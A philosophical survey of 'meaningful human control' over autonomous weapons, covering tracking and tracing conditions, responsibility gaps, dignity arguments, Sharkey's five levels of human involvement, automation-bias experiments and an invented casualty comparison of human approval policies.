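The munition may satisfy the tracking condition over a desert that contains only military vehicles, because it is unlikely to meet situations there that it cannot handle. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow people to secure tracking by arranging the surroundings instead of improving the machine, for example by giving self-driving cars separate lanes. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), which deals with people who work with swarms of machines, divides tracking into representing the world accurately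 and responding to people's values, purposes and changing instructions. The munition could represent the desert accurately, but if a ceasefire began while it was in the air, it could not respond to the new instructions without a recall link. Tracing can hold in either place if the commander understands the weapon and accepts responsibility.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not require anyone to know at launch which object the munition will strike, so over the desert it may pass their test even though it fails Article 36's. Article 36 also requires a positive human act to start each attack, and they do not. Launching the munition is such an act, but a ship's missile defence might switch itself on under conditions that the captain and engineers had chosen and understood. That system would fail Article 36's test but could still meet both of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions.

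Variant A, ten minutes over one empty square kilometre, meets both conditions more easily because so little can change. In variant B, an operator performs the positive act for every strike but has only seconds to do it. This approval helps with tracking only if the operator would withhold it when the vehicle on the screen was a civilian lorry. Tracing may also fail if the commander counts on the operator to catch mistakes while the operator trusts the machine.

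### Whose reasons count?

Suppose a commander wants a radar beside a hospital destroyed at once, but the government's rules of engagement forbid strikes there. The weapon cannot follow both. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that people must decide case by case whose reasons a system should track, and that a designer's or legislator's reasons may count instead of the operator's. They accept that people who agree on the condition may disagree about whether a particular weapon meets it.

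Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio later ordered reasons on a "proximity scale", from near ones, such as a driver's intention to steer right, to distant ones, such as the plan to get home safely. A self-driving car can respond perfectly to near reasons and still fail to respond to distant ones, as Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) explain in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. The scale helps designers find conflicts but does not settle them. A weapon that always put distant reasons first would obey the rule about hospitals, but it would also overrule a commander who had just learned that the staff and patients had left.

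In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) raised the problem that "reasons" can mean two things. A motivating reason is a state of mind that moves someone to act, and a normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. Someone who wrongly believes it will rain has a motivating reason to take an umbrella but no normative one. Several researchers had taken tracking to mean following people's intentions and plans. Veluwenkamp replied that drug addicts also act on their own desires, yet lack control because they cannot respond to the good reasons for stopping. A theory built on guidance control must therefore be about normative reasons.

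But according to many moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, a reason for one person is a reason for everyone. If they are right, a weapon that responds to the reason to minimise deaths responds equally to the commander's reason and the programmer's, so tracking cannot show who is responsible. Veluwenkamp offers three possible responses: deny that all reasons are shared in this way, return to motivating reasons and find a new justification for the theory, or use tracing alone to determine responsibility. Veluwenkamp prefers the last.

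It is the best of the three, since tracing already identifies a responsible person. But it would turn tracking into a requirement that weapons behave well, and human control would have to come from tracing. A machine that always responded to the moral facts, whatever anyone wanted, would meet the tracking condition even though nobody was controlling it. The verdict on the commander who knowingly uses an unlawful weapon would also change, because that weapon does not respond to the reasons against the attack.

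Baum and colleagues reply that the relevant reasons come with a person's role. A supervisor has reasons to look after her own students that a stranger lacks. This works well for their main example, in which one person delegates correspondence to an AI assistant. In an army, the people who plan an attack and the commander who orders it share the duty to avoid excessive civilian harm, so the same reason still applies to several of them.

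### Can a weapon track proportionality?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agreed with critics that the robots of 2018 could not follow the reasoning that the law of war requires. A robot that started attacks unsupervised in an unstructured environment would therefore be outside meaningful human control. This judgement depends on the technology, and they left open that future weapons might do better.

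Because their "system" includes people, a commander can weigh the expected civilian harm against the advantage of destroying a radar, so the machine doesn't have to. The commander also sets limits within which that judgement holds, and the munition only has to stay within them, perhaps by breaking off if it detects other vehicles nearby. Military advantage is harder to handle this way. Destroying the radar may gain little if the air raid it threatened is already over, and the munition's sensors cannot detect that.

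Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, points out that the relevant reasons may not single out one best action. Proportionality is a likely case, because no common unit measures civilian lives against military advantage, and two careful commanders may disagree about the same strike. A commander could choose one defensible answer in advance for the weapon to follow. The weapon would then track the commander's decision, since the reasons alone did not settle the matter. Kozlovski argues that this also makes tracing harder. A commander may struggle to justify one choice over another when the reasons favoured neither.

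### Turning the conditions into tests and designs

Tracking is hard to measure because it concerns what a system would do in situations that have not arisen. Testers can try only some of these situations, and the wolf program would have passed any test in which only the wolves stood in snow. Whether a system tracks something also depends on the user. A fuel gauge that always reads 10% too high tracks the fuel for a crew that knows about the error, but not for a crew that doesn't. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that people may need to set a reasonable threshold of reliability for each purpose, but they do not propose one.

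Researchers on automated driving have made more progress. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, describes a method for scoring how much control each person involved with an automated car can exert. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) combines driving data with questionnaires, which helps distinguish having control from feeling in control.

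For weapons, Kwik's *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2022) divides control into awareness, weaponeering, control of the context, predictability and accountability. Calvert objects that Kwik concentrates on the operator and neglects others who influence the weapon. Calvert's framework, meant for any autonomous system, adds designers, trainers, regulators and society, who can respond to evaluations with new software, training or rules. It helps identify who should do what, but it doesn't specify how much control is enough. Calvert judges that progress in defence has stalled.

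Baum and colleagues propose that a person write distant reasons down in a document before an AI agent acts. The document states the agent's purposes, what the agent may and may not do, the values it should weigh, and when it must hand a decision back. The person then inspects the results and revises the document. Commanders could write something similar for a munition, but revising it after mistakes is a poor method when a mistake kills people, so the simulated trials that Baum and colleagues suggest would matter much more for weapons than for office assistants.

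Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, go furthest towards a number. They score cyber weapons from 0 to 1 on five points and add the results:

Control = 0.25 × understanding + 0.25 × prediction + 0.30 × override + 0.10 × time to intervene + 0.10 × audit

Nayak and colleagues link understanding and prediction to tracking, and audit to tracing, although how well people understand a weapon seems to belong under tracing. The score needed to pass rises with the probability that the target is civilian. At a probability of 85% it is 0.875, and the best of eleven documented operations scored 0.66. Nayak and colleagues describe the weights and thresholds as illustrative. They also show that a weapon with full marks on four points and 0.60 for override would pass with 0.88, so they require a separate check on each point. Adding the scores lets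 strength in one area make up for weakness in another, whereas a weapon that fails either of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions is outside meaningful human control however well it meets the other.

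## The moral arguments for and against requiring human control

Supporters of human control over weapons may claim that it prevents harm, that killing people without it is wrong in itself, however accurate the machine, or that the law of war requires it. Advocates often don't separate these claims. Eggert (2024), in *Rethinking ‘Meaningful Human Control’*, cites a 2016 memorandum in which Human Rights Watch told CCW delegates that a rule of human control would protect dignity, help armies obey the law and make people accountable. The claim about harm depends on how well people and machines perform, so it could become false if machines improve, without affecting the other two. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, for instance, oppose autonomous weapons even if the weapons follow the rules of war better than people do.

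### Who makes fewer mistakes?

The argument from error has the premise that autonomous weapons will sometimes misjudge distinction or proportionality. If a person in control would prevent many of those errors, attackers ought to keep a person in control. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021) support the premise with tests in which people got image-recognition systems to classify school buses as ostriches and turtles as rifles.

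The roboticist Ronald Arkin replied that soldiers have a poor record too. Fear, anger and frustration lead them to break the law of war, and a robot has none of these emotions. Engineers could also program it to be slower to fire. Arkin admitted that "daunting problems" remained, especially in recognising targets, and did not assume that anyone would solve them. But if machines come to kill fewer civilians than soldiers do, anyone who supports human control only to prevent harm ought to stop supporting it.

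Amoroso and Tamburrini answer that a machine that performs better on average may still make mistakes a person would not, because the two fail in different ways. This is a good reason to combine them if the person corrects more errors than they add.

The number of attacks matters as well as the error rate. Renic and Schwarz (2023), in *Crimes of Dispassion*, worry that dispassionate, highly systematised force will lead to more violence, whereas Arkin counts the lack of emotion as an advantage. Both could be right, because if a weapon halves the civilian deaths per strike but its owners carry out three times as many strikes, total civilian deaths rise by half.

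### Who answers for the dead?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that a just war requires someone to be responsible for the killing. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, set out his reasons for thinking that nobody would be responsible:

- The designers built the machine to learn from experience, so they could not predict or control what it would do.
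- The commander ordered something else, and is no more responsible than an officer whose subordinate disobeys.
- The machine cannot be responsible, because nobody can punish a thing that cannot suffer. If it could suffer, its life would probably matter too, and there would be no moral gain in sending it to war instead of a soldier.

Sparrow concluded that it is wrong to fight with such weapons.

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, argues that the commander does have control. He defines a commander as controlling an outcome if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and it would not occur in those situations without the order. The outcome can be a risk. A commander who sends the radar hunter over a valley controls whether the valley's traffic faces, say, a one-in-fifty chance of a wrongful strike, though not whether the weapon hits a particular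 bus. Himmelreich thinks this control is enough to ground part of the commander's responsibility, which may mean a duty to explain and apologise even where blame would be unfair.

That answers Sparrow when the commander knew the risk, but Himmelreich sets aside the question of what a commander has to know. Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that a court can convict someone of a war crime only if they acted with intent or knowledge. A commander who could not have foreseen a bizarre error has a defence, and the engineers and testers may have one too. They also don't think the state can fill this gap in responsibility by paying for the damage, because compensation does not condemn a wrong as a criminal trial does. Eggert replies that victims may be owed compensation even if no individual is guilty, so the gap matters only if someone ought to be punished.

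Simpson and Müller reject Sparrow's responsibility gap by comparing robots with child soldiers. The children are not fully responsible for the people they kill, but the adults who arm them are. Simpson and Müller argue that the generals and politicians who send out robots are likewise responsible for the robots' unjust killings. They do accept that there can be a gap in blame. If an engineer builds a bridge to a sensible standard and a once-in-300-years downpour destroys it, people may die without anyone being at fault. They argue that the same can be true when a weapon that is as reliable as morality requires kills a civilian.

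To decide how reliable autonomous weapons must be, Simpson and Müller consider how risk is distributed as well as how many people die. Suppose 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of dying, so that 40 deaths are expected. One policy cuts this to 11 deaths but raises the risk for a million people to 1 in 100,000. This is objectionable because it puts those people in greater danger for the sake of everyone else. Another policy removes the risk for half the population and halves it for the rest, so everyone is safer and 10 deaths are expected. Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons could resemble this second policy, with no risk for the attacker's soldiers and less risk for enemy civilians than a human army would pose. They permit the weapons only if civilians' risk falls and is as low as technology can make it.

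If a human check would lower the risk further, their own condition requires it. Their comparison also assumes that the war will happen anyway. If leaders start more wars because they can send machines, the risk to some civilians should be compared with their risk in peace.

### Killing without deciding whom

Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, raised the concern in a 2013 report that even an accurate weapon could wrong the people it kills. Peter Asaro had argued along similar lines. Their premise is that nobody should die in an attack unless a person, who can understand what a life is worth, has judged that the killing is justified. They conclude that people must not leave the decision to a machine, because it cannot make that judgement. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser reached a similar conclusion by arguing that killing in war ought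 to be done for the right moral reasons, and that a machine cannot act for moral reasons at all.

The ICRC's ethical argument for banning autonomous weapons that target people is that a machine process should not determine who lives or dies. The objection applies to attacks on enemy soldiers as well as civilians, and making the weapons more accurate would not answer it.

But if killing without considering the victim violates dignity, so does much of ordinary war. Gunners who shell a trench do not consider each soldier in it, and a landmine explodes under whoever treads on it. Defenders of the dignity argument can point to the treaty ban on anti-personnel mines, though the main reason for it was the harm to civilians. Artillery is a harder case for them. Their best answer is that someone has at least decided to kill the people in that trench at that time, whereas nobody decides on the people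 a loitering weapon finds an hour later. The difference is real, but it depends on how specifically a human decided who would be killed, so a commander could remove most of it by setting tight enough limits on the weapon at launch.

The philosopher Alex Leveringhaus, whose argument Eggert discusses, doubts that the difference matters. Programmers choose the category "enemy combatant" and the machine identifies its members, but a soldier also shoots people because they are enemy combatants. Eggert replies that the soldier can at least understand what it means to kill someone. She recognizes that this is not enough, since a sadist may understand it fully and enjoy the killing. Perhaps the capacity for guilt and regret matters instead, but we would then have to weigh its value against the lives that more precise targeting might save.

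Susanne Burri, whom Amoroso and Tamburrini quote, compares an autonomous weapon to a lion, which shows its prey no disrespect, but this leaves out the person who releases the lion. Francis and Karhu consider that person in *Getting machines to do your dirty work*. They argue that it is sometimes permissible to program a machine to do what it would be wrong for a human to do, partly because the programmer does not know who will be harmed and who will benefit. According to the dignity argument, that same ignorance makes the killing wrong.

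### Rules for people who could break them

Article 36 made a further argument in a footnote to its 2013 paper. Nobody can say exactly when civilian harm becomes excessive, so anyone who applies the rule of proportionality has to make a moral judgement. The rules get their force from people repeatedly choosing to follow them, and that choice has value only if they could have chosen otherwise. Nobody is likely to want a machine that is free to break the law. If machines made these judgements, the law would therefore no longer be built on people's moral decisions.

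A commander's decision to launch meets part of this demand, because the commander is free to refuse, but it gives up the chance to choose again. Eggert recalls Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a computer's warning of an American missile attack to be a false alarm. A munition that searches an empty square kilometre for ten minutes leaves little to decide after launch. But if it searches a valley for two hours, someone should judge whether hitting a particular truck beside a particular bus is proportionate, and no free agent does. So the argument supports requiring a decision for each attack only when combined with Richard Moyes's claim that there is a limit to how much one legal judgement can cover.

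Even if the law did require human control, that would not show that morality does. Eggert notes that the law permits some morally wrong killings, such as the incidental killing of civilians by an army with an unjust cause.

### From three jobs to five levels

Amoroso and Tamburrini use the arguments from error, responsibility and dignity to work out what control should consist of. A person must catch the weapon's failures, be in a position to bear criminal responsibility, and act as the moral agent behind any decision that affects people's lives. Control is meaningful only if people do all three jobs. To say how closely people must be involved, they adapt a five-level scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

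1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects targets and a person must approve them before the attack.
4. A program selects and attacks targets while a person supervises and can stop it.
5. A program selects and attacks targets with no human involvement after launch.

The default is level 1 or 2. States could agree on exceptions that depend on what the weapon attacks, where it operates and how it works. Level 4 might be enough for guns that only shoot down missiles, and level 3 for attacks on crewed vehicles in a desert without civilians. Amoroso and Tamburrini rule out level 5 unless the limits on space and time are so tight that the operator is really making the targeting decision. They would not make an exception even for the British Brimstone missile when it searches an area marked out by an operator.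 They add that an early version, which worked only autonomously, was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force had it modified to let a person pick the target with a laser.

The radar hunter fails these standards when it searches 100 square kilometres. Variant A, the ten-minute search of one empty square kilometre, is a borderline case because it resembles Brimstone's box. Variant B, in which an operator approves each strike, is at level 3. States could allow it over an empty desert, but the default would normally apply over a valley with towns.

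One advantage of this method is that it explains why control matters before specifying how much people need. But the cautious default makes sense only if closer human involvement serves all three purposes, or at least does not undermine any of them.

Eggert doubts that control does as much as its supporters expect, since a human controller may be cruel, and may obey the law while doing something immoral. She thinks control helps most with responsibility, because a wrongful killing by a machine becomes a human omission if someone could have stopped it and didn't. That requires a person who can step in after launch, but she argues that the weapon is then hardly autonomous, so demanding control may amount to demanding a ban. This follows largely from her definition of control as direct and in real time. Horowitz and Scharre, by contrast, think a commander can exercise control through what they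 know and decide before launch. A more political objection, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), is that states' reliance on the phrase "meaningful human control" is a major reason they have failed to agree on common measures.

### Does the person in the loop do the job?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its performance warrants. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that this bias erodes people's ability to control AI systems meaningfully.

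Horowitz and Kahn (2023; journal version 2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how readily people defer to a machine. In 2022 they surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. After five practice rounds, participants completed ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to judge whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The advice came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", described as well tested or as still being tested, and the researchers randomised whether it was correct.

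Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. People who had done well during practice were also less likely to switch. These figures include switches to correct answers, so they measure reliance on advice in general, not just mistaken reliance.

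*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared the mistakes of cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with those of civilians. The 236 cadets took the same test in May 2025, and the 702 civilians were people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, the cadets followed wrong AI advice an estimated 8.3% of the time and the civilians 18.2%, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores. The cadets were no better at accepting correct advice. In both groups, rejections of correct advice made up 44–45% of the trials in which the AI disagreed with the participant.

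Training may explain the cadets' advantage, but Kahn and colleagues could not prove it, and the civilians had taken the test three years earlier. Even the cadets followed wrong advice about one time in twelve, in a test where no lives were at stake. Rejecting correct information can also be deadly, as in 1988, when the crew of the USS Vincennes disregarded what the ship's combat system correctly showed and shot down an Iranian airliner. The experiment may also overstate how well human operators would do, because participants made their own judgement before seeing the advice, whereas in variant B the operator sees the machine's choice first.

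### When approval costs lives

Suppose an army's munitions find 1,000 real radar trucks and mistake 20 civilian trucks, each with one driver, for radar trucks. If no human has to approve the strikes, the munitions attack at once. All 20 drivers die, and 1% of the strikes on real radar trucks also kill a passer-by.

Now suppose operators must approve each strike. They reject 15 of the lorries and approve everything else. But each approval takes 30 seconds, during which trucks move and people come near, so 4% of the strikes on real trucks now kill a passer-by. A third option adds an automatic check just before impact. The munition breaks off if someone has come too close, which brings the figure back to 1%. These numbers are invented, but a real case could have the same structure.

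| Expected civilian deaths | No approval | Approval | Approval plus automatic check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lorry drivers | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| Passers-by | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| Total | 30 | 45 | 15 |

The operators catch most of the machine's errors, but 15 more people die when their approval is required, because of the delay. The argument from error counts against requiring approval if the army has only the first two options, but supports requiring it if the army can add the automatic check.

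Responsibility gives less guidance. On Himmelreich's account, a commander who knows these rates is responsible for the risk with or without operator approval. Sparrow's argument favours approval only if the operators have enough time and information to be responsible for what they approve. For Simpson and Müller, it also matters who bears the risk. Dropping approval saves 15 lives overall but quadruples the deaths among lorry drivers. If nobody knows in advance who will be driving and who will be walking past, everyone can welcome the change. If the drivers are a separate group, they can object to being endangered for the sake of others, particularly if a human army would have posed less risk to them. Simpson and Müller's demand for the lowest feasible risk favours the automatic check.

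The argument from dignity mainly concerns the trucks' crews, whom the army means to kill. Someone who thinks the crews are owed a human decision whatever the consequences must accept 15 more civilian deaths if the automatic check is unavailable. Anyone who disagrees has to say how many additional deaths a 30-second human judgement could justify. Article 36's legal argument also supports a human decision when each strike needs its own assessment, but the law of war requires attackers to take feasible precautions to spare civilians. A commander who had seen these figures would therefore have a legal reason not to rely on human approval without the automatic check.
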